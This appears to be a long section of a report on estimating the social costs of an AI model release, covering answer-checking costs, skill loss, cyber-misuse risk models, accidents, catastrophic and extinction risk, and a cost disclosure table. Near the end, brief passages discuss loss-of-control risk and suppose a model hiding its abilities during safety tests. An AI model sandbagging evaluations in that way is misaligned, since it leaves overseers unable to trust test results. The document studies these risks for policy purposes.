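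One way to value this damage is to count the time people spend checking answers. Suppose users pass on 1% of the hypothetical model's 365 billion answers to someone else, and recipients check one in ten of those. If each check takes ten minutes and an hour is worth $30, the recipients spend $1.8 billion worth of time. Now suppose 2% of the answers passed on are false. Checking only those would cost $365 million, but recipients don't know which answers are false, so they have to check true ones too. Making the model more accurate won't reduce the cost until people trust it enough to check less, and then the remaining errors will do more damage. A disclosure should subtract the checking people would have done anyway and add the losses from errors nobody catches.

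The costs of dependence call for a different method, because even what customers pay can be misleading. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) asked college students how much money they would need to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. Students wanted to be paid to stop alone. But they used the apps partly because other students did, and on average they were willing to pay for an arrangement in which they and the other participating students at their university all stopped.

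AI writing tools could have the same effect. Suppose each of 1,000 students would need to be paid $50 to give up a tool while the others kept it, but would pay $20 for the whole class to lose it. A conventional survey would ask only about giving it up alone and record a benefit of $50,000, but the students' willingness to pay for its removal implies that the tool's existence costs them $20,000. A developer could ask users of its current model both questions before releasing the next one.

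Such surveys work best when the product is familiar and the alternative is clear. Few people can say what they would pay to prevent a slight decline in trust in the news, and respondents often name similar sums for small and large harms. The answers also depend on income and on whether people notice the harm. For example, someone who has slowly lost the ability to write without help may report being satisfied.

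Klowden and Tao describe students who turn to AI almost immediately for their coursework and get the right answers without developing mathematical skill. This is an observation by people who work in universities, not a measurement, and they call the present metrics for human costs "fuzzy and ill-defined". Where a money value would be little more than a guess, a count is better. A developer could report how many students, after a term of using the tool, fail a test without it, or how many invented citations courts find in legal filings. These counts can't be added to financial costs such as electricity, but readers can compare them from one release to the next.

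### What to forecast and what to monitor

| Cost | Before the release | After the release |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings lost per displaced worker | Forecast from past layoffs | Later pay of displaced workers |
| Number of workers displaced | Wide range that includes zero | Large customers' hiring and staff numbers |
| Creators' income | Range for a few markets with known fees | Commissions and fees in those markets |
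| Time spent checking | Forecast from error tests and a trial with users | Hours spent by editors, teachers and courts |
| Dependence and lost skills | Surveys of current users and short trials | Performance without the tool over several years |
| Trust in public information | No useful forecast | Repeated surveys and counts of false items |

Monitoring can rarely separate one model's effects from those of its rivals, so developers would do better to pay for shared measurements than to run their own. The first measurement has to come before the release, because a poor score on an unaided writing test in 2028 is weak evidence of lost skill if students didn't take the same test in 2026.

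## Estimating harm from misuse, accidents and loss of control

A risk model turns a test result, such as success in a simulated cyberattack, into expected annual harm by quantifying each step between the test and the victims' losses.

### From a test result to a yearly loss

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes a six-step method that the research organisation SaferAI developed using cyberattacks as the test case.

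1. Choose the scenarios. Each one combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack, such as a criminal gang using ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) against a small company. The usual classifications allow 560 combinations, so the analysts keep those that are common, plausible or likely to gain most from a language model.
2. Break each scenario into factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. The chance of success is itself a chain. If an attack has three stages and each works half the time once the previous one has worked, one attempt in eight succeeds.
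3. Estimate every factor for a world without language models, using past frequencies, incident reports and case studies.
4. Choose a test whose tasks resemble the stages of the attack, and on which current models still score well below the maximum.
5. Ask experts to translate test results into factors. For example, if a certain coding task is the hardest a model can reliably solve, how likely is a criminal group with full access to that model to develop a certain piece of malware? The experts answer alone, discuss their answers, revise them and give a range as well as a best guess.
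6. Let a computer draw a value for each factor from the experts' ranges, calculate the harm, and repeat this many times. The result is a spread of possible losses, from which the analysts can read off the chance of exceeding any given amount.

Most of the data goes into the third step. The fifth step starts from a test score but is still a matter of judgement. It can take experts up to a month of part-time work for one risk model, so SaferAI's researchers also had a language model play five cybersecurity experts. The model's answers agreed closely with those of one of two human groups. This gives some reassurance about the simulation but doesn't show which human group was right.

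The $600 million of misuse losses in the hypothetical release could come from a model like this one, with invented inputs:

| Factor | Without the model | With the model | Evidence for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 500 | 550 | Expert judgement |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 25 | Expert judgement, speed tests |
| Chance of success | 5% | 8% | Simulated attacks, then expert judgement |
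| Loss per successful attack | $1 million | $1 million | Assumed unchanged |
| Expected annual harm | $500 million | $1.1 billion | |

No factor rises by more than 60%, but together the increases more than double the harm. The estimate is also sensitive to each judgement. If the experts think the chance of success with the model could be anywhere from 6% to 12%, the added harm ranges from $325 million to $1.15 billion, even with the other inputs held fixed.

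To test whether reviewers would catch bad baseline numbers, the researchers falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, and he disputed all three. The test involved only one reviewer, who was checking the part of the model with the most evidence behind it. Nobody can yet run the same test on the right-hand column.

### A $67.9 billion estimate for one model

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, put a dollar figure on a real model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, it completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in six of ten attempts. For each of ten kinds of attack, they calculate

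added harm = q × N × P × H,

where N is the number of attempts a year without AI, q is the number of extra attempts as a fraction of N, P is the chance that an extra attempt succeeds, and H is the loss when it does. For phishing, that gives 20% of 80 million attempts, or 16 million. If 12% of those succeed and each costs $10,000, the added harm is $19.2 billion.

| Kind of attack | N | q | P | H | Added harm |
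|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account takeover | 80 million | 20% | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Common malware | 20 million | 15% | 12% | $20,000 | $7.2 billion |
| Business email fraud | 2 million | 15% | 20% | $250,000 | $15.0 billion |
| Ransomware, smaller companies | 500,000 | 10% | 30% | $550,000 | $8.25 billion |
| Ransomware, large companies | 50,000 | 10% | 60% | $4 million | $12.0 billion |
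| Data theft, large companies | 25,000 | 10% | 60% | $4 million | $6.0 billion |
| Four kinds of highly sophisticated attack | 12 to 2,500 | 2–5% | 0.1–1% | $50 million to $10 billion | $0.25 billion |
| Total | | | | | $67.9 billion |

The test result affects only the two rows in this table with a 60% chance of success. If the model had failed all ten attempts and everything else stayed the same, the total would still be $49.9 billion. The total depends mainly on q, the assumed number of extra attacks, which nobody has measured for any row. Halving every q would halve the total.

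Few of the other inputs come from data either. Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) estimate global cybercrime damage at $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues took the $500 billion as the total yearly loss without AI and chose values for the ten kinds of attack that add up to it. They call the values in their tables priors, meaning starting assumptions, and say that nobody should use them in a release decision without independent validation.

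The total also depends on the formula, which applies the higher success rates only to the extra attempts. If existing attackers also used the model and succeeded at the same rates, the harm in the first six rows would rise by $96.5 billion. The calculation also assumes that defenders get no benefit from AI. If defensive AI prevented three-quarters of the added harm in the first four rows, the total would fall to about $31 billion.

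The paper's estimates for different kinds of access are as follows, with the three columns showing the effect of the assumed baseline:

| Who can use the model | Baseline $100 billion | Baseline $500 billion | Baseline $1,000 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download it | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
| Public access through the developer's servers | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
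| The same, with safety filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
| Developer's own staff only | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

The estimate that restricting the model to vetted customers would remove more than 99% of the harm follows from assumptions about attackers' access. Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm from each class of attacker by an access factor, which under this restriction ranges from 0.1% for the least skilled criminals to 9% for states. Measuring the actual reduction would require evidence on how often criminals pass identity checks, take over a customer's account or get round the model's refusals. They treat their figures as targets for an audit. To bring the central estimate below $1 billion a year, a benchmark they borrow from state law, restrictions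 would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows.

The calculation gives a fairly good reason to investigate before a public release. Even with the lowest baseline, the added harm would fall below $1 billion only if every q were about 14 times too high. Phishing attempts, for instance, would have to rise by about 1.5% instead of 20%. The calculation is a poor basis for choosing between public and vetted access, because the difference between them is almost entirely assumed in the inputs. It is also of little use for judging the next model of similar ability, since attackers would already have this one.

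The $67.9 billion figure is larger than the $600 million in the hypothetical release largely because its scope is broader. It covers cybercrime worldwide, most of it fraud and common malware, while the $600 million covers 550 criminal groups exploiting software flaws. A developer that published either figure without its scope could make almost any model seem far less or far more harmful than it is.

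### What early access for defenders is worth

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) compares three choices for a model that can find software flaws: release it to everyone, give it to defenders first, or withhold it from both sides. It treats what follows as a race between defender and attacker. The defender has to find a flaw, then write, test and ship a repair, and then wait about nine weeks for users to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and build a way to exploit it, and can also discover the flaw by studying the repair once it ships.

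Their estimates of how often each stage succeeds in a week show that the order of access matters. When both sides use Mythos Preview, the attacker needs about seven weeks on average to be ready and the defender needs about ten to ship a repair. If only the defender has Mythos Preview and the attacker uses the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, the attacker needs nearly twelve weeks, so the defender usually ships first. Withholding Mythos Preview from everyone doesn't achieve this, because the defender takes about thirteen weeks when both sides use Opus 4.6.

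For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the best policy in the model is to give defenders 24 weeks of exclusive access. This lowers the frequency of attacks to 0.27, from 0.34 under immediate public release. Defenders gain 3.48 units, where one unit is the damage from exploiting a completely unrepaired flaw for a week. The developer loses 0.05 units for each week of delay, or 1.2 in all.

The finding that early access is the best choice is more convincing than the 24-week figure. The weekly success rates come from GPT-5.1, a language model that read published test results and played the part of five security experts. When Landolt and colleagues varied those rates within the simulated experts' range of disagreement, early access was still the best choice in 95% of 150 trials, but the typical window fell to 12 weeks. Those trials also modelled a race over one flaw instead of two. The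 best window gets shorter as the cost of delay rises, and the researchers picked that cost from the range in which the choice is not obvious.

The developer in this model counts defenders' losses as if they were its own. A developer that ignored those losses would always release at once, because it would lose something by waiting and gain nothing. This is the same external-cost problem, since a staged release would be better for society in this setting.

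In the hypothetical release, defenders get almost the same head start, and the estimated saving from staging over the first year was $400 million, assuming no similar rival models. *The Oracle's Gambit* suggests a smaller saving of roughly $230 million, if losses fell in proportion to attacks, by about 21%. This figure applies the reduction to the $1.1 billion total in the risk model above, which is the closest match because the paper's attack frequency covers 48 weeks and includes attacks that were possible with the older model.

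Even that depends on attackers not getting the model during the window and on rivals not releasing an equivalent. It also applies only to harm that a software fix can stop. Phishing and email fraud account for half of the $67.9 billion estimate, and much of that fraud would continue no matter how early defenders got the model.

### Accidents and losses outside the company

Accidents are easier to estimate than attacks because the developer doesn't have to guess how many criminals will try to use the model. The developer multiplies the number of tasks by the accident rate and the average loss. If 1% of the hypothetical model's requests are agent tasks, it will carry out 3.65 billion of them in a year. If one in a million causes a serious accident, such as deleting a customer's records, and the average loss is $20,000, there will be 3,650 accidents and $73 million of losses.

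Developers can partly measure the accident rate before release. About 3 million tasks without a serious accident would give 95% confidence that the true rate is below one in a million, provided the trial tasks are like the real ones. A developer's own engineers could run that many tasks during internal use. But they are likely to notice mistakes that a hurried customer would miss, so the rate will probably be higher after release.

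It also depends on how much access customers give the model. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, studies a company that decides how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on protecting it from intruders. The company's profit is

(θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α / (α + d)] × λαθ − d.

Here α is the extent of deployment, d is security spending, θ is the AI's capability, μ is how well the company is organised to use it, and λ is the severity of a breach. The first two terms are the benefit of using AI minus the growing cost of fitting it into the business. The fraction in brackets is the chance of a breach, and λαθ is the damage. Damage grows with capability because Choi assumes that companies give more capable systems wider access to data and more freedom to act.

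When λθ is above 1, so that some security spending is worthwhile, the most profitable deployment is

α = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ).

A more severe breach means less deployment. But λ contains only the company's own losses. Choi points out that harm to others raises the loss that matters for society, and a simple way to include it is to add a term e for what outsiders lose, on the same scale as λ. The best deployment for society is then

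α = θ + μ + 1 − 2√((λ + e)θ),

which is lower than the company's choice whenever e is above zero. With θ = 4, μ = 3, λ = 1 and e = 1.25, the two choices compare as follows:

| | Company ignores outsiders | Company counts all losses |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | 4 | 2 |
| Security spending | 4 | 4 |
| Chance of a breach | 50% | 33% |
| Company's profit | 8 | 5.3 |
| Outsiders' loss | 10 | 3.3 |
| Net result for society | −2 | +2 |

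The company that ignores harm to outsiders deploys twice as much AI and spreads the same security budget over it. It makes more profit, but society would have been better off if the company had used no AI.

A more capable model can widen the gap between how much the company deploys and what is best for society. If capability rises from 1 to 2 while μ, λ and e stay the same, the company expands its deployment from 3 to about 3.2, but the best level for society falls from 2 to about 1.8. These results assume that capability brings wider access. A company can prevent this by limiting each AI system to the data its task requires, and Choi expects the problem to shrink or vanish when it does.

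The developer should forecast accidents from the access its customers are likely to grant rather than the access it recommends in its manual. To estimate this, it could check the permissions that customers gave its previous model.

### Rare and extreme losses

The same calculation is much less reliable for catastrophes, because no record of past events can confirm their probability. A loss of $10 trillion with a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000 has an expected value of $1 billion. That is more than the $600 million of expected misuse losses in the hypothetical release, so including it could change the whole estimate.

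If researchers had watched systems like this for fifty years and seen no catastrophe, they would still know little about the yearly probability of one. The chance of fifty years without a catastrophe is 95% if the yearly probability is 1 in 1,000, 99.5% if it is 1 in 10,000, and 99.95% if it is 1 in 100,000. The record is almost equally likely in all three cases, but the expected loss falls from $10 billion a year at the highest probability to $100 million at the lowest. Showing with 95% confidence that the yearly probability is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 years without a catastrophe, and the systems would have to stay the same throughout.

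Anterola and colleagues decline to put a number on the harm from biological weapons because there have been practically no sophisticated modern attacks from which to calculate how often people try, how often they succeed or how many they would harm. Experts can estimate each stage, but there are too few attacks to check their estimates against. The available tests are also hard to interpret. In Anthropic's trials, people using Claude Opus 4.5 produced protocols that scored almost twice as high as those of people without it, but the samples were small and its successor appeared slightly less helpful. Good written advice may also make little difference if the practical stages remain very difficult, though laboratory automation could make them easier.

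Harm from loss of control is even harder to estimate, because there are no past cases to start from. SaferAI's researchers believe their six steps should work for it, but they have tested them in depth only on cyberattacks. Anterola and colleagues study AI that automates AI research, one possible route to losing control, and they measure the speed of progress instead of estimating harm. They propose extra safeguards if a company's models improve at five times the earlier rate for at least three months. On a combined index of test scores, Anthropic's models gained 16 points in the 134 days before Mythos Preview, about 2.7 times the earlier rate. A developer could publish such an indicator before a release as a warning sign, but it can't be added to a total in dollars.

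Analysts can get some evidence about a rare event by dividing it into less rare ones. Suppose a catastrophe requires three safeguards to fail, and tests show that each fails 5% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three will fail together once in 8,000 occasions. But if there is also a 1% chance that the model hid its abilities during the tests and would defeat all three safeguards, the probability of catastrophe is at least 1 in 100. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* predicts that hidden or undetected abilities will matter more than any other input once analysts include them, because they would make every other estimate too low.

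Averaging experts' answers can hide a similar problem. If one expert puts the yearly probability of the $10 trillion loss at 1 in a million and another at 1 in 1,000, the ordinary average gives an expected loss of about $5 billion. The geometric mean, which some analysts prefer for very small probabilities, gives about $316 million. Because the choice of average changes the result about sixteenfold, readers need both experts' answers.

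The disclosure should also list rare, extreme losses separately from ordinary ones. A certain loss of $1 billion and a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $10 trillion have the same expected value, but a large company could pay for the first and no company could pay for the second. The decision to release a system also depends on how much the release changes the risk. If it raises the yearly probability of the $10 trillion loss from 1 in 10,000 to 1.1 in 10,000, it adds $100 million of expected harm per year, not $1 billion. The $10 trillion figure is for damage that people survive, and putting a value on human extinction is a separate problem.

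### Harms nobody has listed

Every estimate so far begins with a list of scenarios, and any harm missing from the list counts as zero. Risk models can include a standard "leak term" for causes nobody has thought of, but SaferAI's team set it to zero for simplicity. The team also favoured scenarios with familiar attacks over those with new ones, such as an AI agent attacking self-driving cars. It defends this choice for a twelve-month forecast, arguing that new kinds of attack will probably be a small part of the total in that time. This assumption is reasonable for criminals using a slightly better tool, but much less so for a model with abilities that no earlier model had.

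*Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that analysts can't give probabilities to catastrophes they haven't imagined, and that they tend to imagine only larger versions of what has already happened. It proposes that one group write detailed stories of how a catastrophe could unfold, including what might have stopped it. Insurance underwriters would then estimate the likelihood and cost of each scenario, and decision-makers would receive a summary of the results. The two groups would work independently, so that the writers don't drop a scenario because it would be hard to price.

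This makes the list longer without showing when it is complete. Developers can roughly estimate how many hazards are missing with a method that biologists use to count animals. Suppose two teams work separately, one lists 20 hazards and the other 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found 10 of the first team's 20, which suggests that it finds about half of all hazards. Its 15 would then be half of a total of 30. The teams have named 25 between them, so about five are missing. Teams with similar training will overlook the same things, so the true number is probably higher, and the method doesn't measure how severe the missing hazards are. Still, if the two lists barely overlap, the developer can tell that many hazards are missing.

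The disclosure's table should include an entry for unlisted hazards, marked "not estimated", because readers would take an omission to mean zero harm. If the developer can withdraw the model quickly, it should say how quickly, since fast withdrawal limits the damage from any unexpected hazard.

### False precision

An obvious objection is that these estimates present guesses as measurements. "$67.9 billion" is stated to three significant figures, though its most important input isn't known to even one. People can quote such a number without its caveats, and a developer that wants a particular answer can find reasonable-looking inputs to produce it. A board may also give a precise cost more attention than an equally serious one that nobody could quantify.

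The usual reply is that a release decision already implies an estimate of harm. Suppose a staged release would take six months longer and deprive customers of $150 million of value, after subtracting the other social costs of serving them. A board that cares about outsiders and releases at once is assuming that the staged release would prevent less than $150 million of harm.

Numerical forecasts are also easier to prove wrong. Almost any outcome could be described as "a significant increase in ransomware", but a forecast that losses will rise tenfold is clearly wrong if they don't. One of SaferAI's risk models predicts that criminal groups will carry out substantially more ransomware attacks once language models master a particular security test. The researchers expect the increase to be large enough for security companies to see, so the risk model needs revision if it doesn't come.

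This reply is right that assumptions need to be stated, but it doesn't justify such precise figures. The board's choice implies only that the harm prevented is below $150 million, and the decision would be the same at $5 million or $140 million. The choice doesn't imply even that if the board ignores harm to outsiders or follows a rule, such as never releasing a model that fails a certain test. For catastrophes, a range of probabilities spanning a factor of a hundred may be the most precise estimate anyone can honestly give.

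A developer can often avoid the false precision by working backwards from the decision. In the hypothetical release, the decision depends on whether staging would prevent more than $150 million of harm. The two estimates without rivals, $230 million and $400 million, both exceed that amount, so the difference between them doesn't matter much. If three rivals are about to release similar models, staging prevents only $5 million of harm, and the decision changes. The board would therefore learn more from good evidence about its rivals' release dates than from another month spent estimating the success rate of attacks.

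## Putting the costs into one statement

The costs of the hypothetical release are now stated in dollars, tonnes, litres, years of life and probabilities. Before a board can compare two release plans, someone has to decide which of these costs to add together and what price to put on each.

### Five accounting methods

| Method | What it needs | What it hides | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit analysis | A money value for every gain and loss, and a discount rate | Who gains and who loses | Governments, mainly for regulations and public works |
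| Environmental profit and loss account | Data from suppliers and a price for each kind of damage to nature | Harm to workers, customers and the public | PUMA, its then parent company Kering, Novo Nordisk, Philips |
| Impact-weighted accounts | Ordinary accounts plus money values for effects on workers, customers and nature | Harm that a benefit elsewhere cancels out | Researchers and companies experimenting with the method |
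| True cost accounting | Data on health, poverty and pollution across a whole industry | How much of the total comes from one kind of harm | UN agencies and food researchers |
| Separate lines in their own units | Measurements | Which lines matter most | Companies reporting under the European sustainability rules |

Cost-benefit analysis combines all the costs and benefits into one net figure. Over twelve months, if no rival releases a similar model, the staged plan prevents $400 million in misuse losses and costs customers $150 million of value, for a net benefit of $250 million. That figure would be the same if the customers were hospitals and the victims were hedge funds, or the reverse, because a dollar counts the same whoever gains or loses it.

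The sportswear company PUMA (2011) published the first environmental profit and loss account, which valued the damage that PUMA and its suppliers did in 2010 at €145 million. Greenhouse gases and water use came to about €47 million each, land use to €37 million, air pollution to €11 million and waste to €3 million. PUMA's own offices, shops, warehouses and logistics caused €8 million of the total, while the production of raw materials such as leather and cotton caused €83 million. Despite its name, the account included only costs, and these did not affect PUMA's reported earnings.

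PUMA announced that it would add five auditors to the team of 13 that checks supplier factories, and hire a chemical engineer to look for more sustainable materials. It later drew up accounts for individual products. PwC's *Environmental impact of consumer products laid bare* reports that a more sustainable shoe and T-shirt did a third less damage than conventional ones. PUMA also promised to extend the account to wages, working conditions, jobs and taxes, according to PwC's *Puma's reporting highlights global business challenges* (2011). The account evidently helped PUMA see where the damage was. But PwC advised PUMA on the project, and neither company's announcements show that the damage fell from €145 million.

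A Harvard Business School project developed impact-weighted accounts, which add such values to a company's financial results. Suppose an AI company makes a profit of $500 million, causes $300 million of harm to outsiders and gives customers $400 million of value beyond what they pay. Its adjusted result is $600 million, which is higher than its ordinary profit and does not show the harm separately.

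Researchers have applied true cost accounting mostly to food. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization put the hidden costs of the world's food systems at $12.7 trillion a year in its 2023 report. Another estimate was $19 trillion, with a range of $7.2 trillion to $51.8 trillion. In the organization's next report, illness from unhealthy diets made up 70% of the total, so a reader who regards diet as a private choice would subtract that share.

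Listing each cost separately avoids arguments about prices. But readers still have to decide whether 95 million litres of water matters more than ten cyberattacks, and nobody can check the weights they use. The best release disclosure would probably report each cost in its own unit, add a money value where there is a defensible price, and leave catastrophes and transfers out of the sum.

### The choices that move a total

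Economists calculate the value of a statistical life from what people would pay to avoid small risks of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) reports that US agencies use values of about that size or higher. Spread over 40 remaining years of life, $10 million comes to $250,000 a year, the figure in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023). The estimate for displaced workers in the hypothetical release assumed $200,000 a year. Using $250,000 instead would raise the cost of their shortened lives from $250 million to about $313 million.

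Richer people can pay more for safety, so the value of a statistical life rises with income. A company that used a different value for each country could lower its reported costs by moving a risk from a rich country to a poor one. A worldwide disclosure should use one value for everyone and also report the number of deaths or years of life lost.

The discount rate matters most for distant losses. Economists often calculate it as

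r = δ + η × g,

where δ is impatience, g is the growth of consumption, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. With growth of 2% a year, an analyst who chooses δ = 1% and η = 2 gets a rate of 5%. One who chooses δ = 0 and η = 1 gets 2%. The table shows the present value of a $1 billion loss.

| When the loss occurs | At 1% | At 2% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 10 years | $905 million | $820 million | $614 million |
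| In 50 years | $608 million | $372 million | $87 million |
| In 100 years | $370 million | $138 million | $7.6 million |

Lowering the discount rate from 5% to 2% multiplies the reported cost of a loss a century away by 18, but makes almost no difference to the reported cost of fraud committed this year.

Analysts can also use η to give more weight to poorer people's losses. They multiply each loss by (average income / the person's income)^η. With an average income of $60,000 and η = 1, a dollar lost by someone who earns $20,000 counts as three dollars. A higher η gives more weight to poor people today, but if future generations are richer, it also raises the discount rate and so gives their losses less weight.

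Weights also stop transfers from cancelling out. The 10,000 displaced workers lose $840 million. If each misses six months of work at $50,000 a year, $250 million of that is lost output, and the other $590 million can count as a transfer to employers and their customers. If the workers earn $60,000, the people who gain earn $180,000 and η = 1, each dollar gained counts a third as much as a dollar lost, and the transfer leaves society the equivalent of $393 million worse off. Few developers will know the gainers' incomes, so the disclosure can use unweighted figures as long as it shows who bears each cost.

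Cost-benefit analysis normally lets one person's gain offset another's loss, because the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. This is easier to defend for a government that makes thousands of decisions, since people who lose from one may gain from another. A developer keeps part of the gain and may never pay the losers anything. The disclosure should include benefits to customers, but in a separate column. A developer that wants to subtract these benefits from other people's losses should state whether it will compensate the people who lose.

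### When an extreme loss overwhelms the sum

A small chance of an extreme loss can outweigh everything else in a cost-benefit analysis, as Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*. He was writing about global warming, but his list of other possible catastrophes included "runaway computer systems".

His argument starts from the idea that money matters more to people who have less of it. If η = 2, an extra dollar is worth four times as much to someone whose consumption has halved, and 10,000 times as much after a fall of 99%. Such falls would have little effect on the calculation if they were improbable enough. Under a bell curve with a known spread, the probability of a huge loss shrinks so quickly that the worst cases add almost nothing.

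But analysts have to estimate the spread from limited data. Once they allow for errors in that estimate, the curve has a "fat tail", meaning the probability shrinks much more slowly as losses grow. Weitzman proved that the value of an extra dollar then grows faster than the probability shrinks, so its expected value is infinite. Collecting more data doesn't solve the problem, because no finite amount of data is enough to determine how often the most extreme events occur.

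To get a finite answer, he set a minimum level of consumption, below which society as we know it ends. The minimum depends on λ, the value of avoiding that outcome, measured in years of consumption. With η = 2, his formulas imply that society would give up a share of its consumption equal to

qλ / (1 + qλ)

to remove a catastrophe with probability q. In Weitzman's example, q is 0.5% and λ is 1,000, which gives 83%. If λ is 100, roughly the value of one person's life in years of consumption, the share falls to 33%. Nobody knows the right λ for a civilisation.

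Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objects that under Weitzman's assumption humanity would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid no matter how unlikely a collision was. Pindyck, in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, shows that the infinite result disappears if the value of an extra dollar has a limit. Both are right about the infinite result, but Weitzman had anticipated this reply. A limit replaces the infinite value with a very large one that depends on the limit the analyst chooses.

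Nordhaus also objects that Weitzman's theorem describes a danger without including any policy that might reduce it, and this objection is more useful for a release decision. If delaying a model wouldn't change the probability of a catastrophe, the catastrophe has no bearing on whether to delay, however terrible it would be.

Nordhaus also describes how planners who prepare for the worst earthquake in 100 years can check their analysis by repeating it for rarer earthquakes and seeing whether their building rules keep changing. For example, suppose yearly losses of $10 billion, $20 billion and $40 billion have probabilities of 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. They add $100 million, $20 million and $4 million to the expected loss, so the analyst can safely stop there. If the losses are instead $10 billion, $1 trillion and $100 trillion, with the same probabilities, they add $100 million,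 $1 billion and $10 billion, and any stopping point is arbitrary.

### How much extinction risk Jones's models accept

Jones asks how much risk of extinction a society should accept for faster growth. In his simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. A year of life is currently worth about six years of average consumption, and its value rises as people get richer. The best policy is to keep using AI until a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption (10% / 1%), and then stop.

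| η | Years of AI use | Consumption rises to | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

If η is 1, people gain the same satisfaction from each doubling of consumption. If it is 2 or more, satisfaction has a ceiling, so more consumption soon stops being worth the danger. The result is also very sensitive to the risk. At 2% a year, the ratio is 10% / 2% = 5, which is below six, and in all three cases it is best not to start.

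In a second model, society faces the risk only once, when it adopts AI. With η = 2, it should accept a risk of up to 4.9% for 10% growth, and only 7.1% even for infinite consumption. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk at 10% growth rises to 29%, because longer lives compensate for a risk of death much better than extra consumption does.

Jones says he made up the yearly risks, and he leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. Houlden extends *The AI Dilemma* to include a pause and economic growth without AI, and finds a weaker case for accepting high risks. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people would consider the first much worse, because it could prevent all later generations from existing.

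His limits also apply to the whole technology, so developers can't each use them separately. If 20 developers each took an independent 4.9% risk, the chance of extinction would be 63%.

In a later paper, Jones considers how much to spend on reducing the risk. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's US economic output per person. In the main example, the danger comes after ten years, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending one year's entire output would remove a quarter. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of output every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The calculation gives no weight to future generations.

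Jones then varied these assumptions in 10 million simulations. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output, but in a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was low or spending did little to reduce it. The effect of spending is the weakest input, since there is no record of how much safety a given sum buys, and Jones told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't give an exact number. The general conclusion that much more spending on catastrophic risks is justified is easier to accept than any particular percentage, and Shulman and Thornley also reach it through ordinary cost-benefit analysis in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*.

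The estimated cost of the hypothetical release depends heavily on which catastrophe is assumed. An extra 1 in 100,000 yearly risk of the survivable $10 trillion loss has an expected cost of $100 million. If the catastrophe were extinction, avoiding the same increase in risk would be worth $100 to each American, valuing a life at $10 million, or $34 billion for the United States alone. That is about eleven times the total of all the other losses in the statement below that fall on parties other than the developer.

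### A probability limit

A developer or regulator could instead set a maximum probability of catastrophe and refuse any release whose risk exceeds it. This avoids choosing λ, and large profits can't justify a risk above the limit. It also suits losses that no company could pay for. Putting a price on catastrophe implies that somebody will compensate the victims, which would be impossible after an extinction because nobody would be left alive.

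The developer still has to estimate the probability. Suppose the limit on added risk is 1 in 50,000 a year. The developer's best estimate is 1 in 100,000, but the plausible range runs from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 10,000. The best estimate is within the limit, but the top of the range exceeds it. Applying the limit to the top of the range gives the developer a reason to look for evidence that narrows the range.

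This limit, like Jones's, must cover all releases together. Even when a release passes, the disclosure should state its probability. Weitzman criticises analysts who treat small, imprecise probabilities as zero, and a limit can easily become an excuse to do that.

The best argument against a strict limit, based on Jones's result on longer lives, is that an AI system that cures diseases might prevent more deaths than it risks causing. That gives the people who set the limit a reason to consider benefits, but it doesn't justify letting the developer, which profits from the release, raise the limit for its own model.

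### The hypothetical release on one page

The statement covers twelve months of immediate public access, with agent tasks making up 1% of requests. The baseline is a world in which nobody releases a similar model. The inputs for the example's running costs, training costs and several of the ranges are invented.

Grade A means the figure comes from the developer's own records. Grade B means it was calculated from measurements of similar systems, C means it is a judgement based on some data, and D means it is an untested assumption.

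| Line | Best estimate | Range | Grade | Who bears it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running the model | $2.9 billion | $2.6–3.2 billion | A | Developer | Budget of $8,000 per million requests |
| Time spent checking answers | $1.8 billion | $0.2–14.6 billion | D | Readers, editors, teachers | Assumed rates of sharing and checking |
| Misuse | $600 million | $325 million–1.15 billion | C | Victims of attacks | Simulated attacks and expert judgement |
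| Displaced workers' lost output | $250 million | $0–1 billion | C | Workers and their families | Adoption forecast and past layoffs |
| Displaced workers' shorter lives (1,250 years) | $250 million | $0–1.2 billion | C | Workers and their families | Research on past layoffs, scaled down |
| Accidents | $73 million | $24–219 million | B | Customers and the people whose records they hold | Trial tasks |
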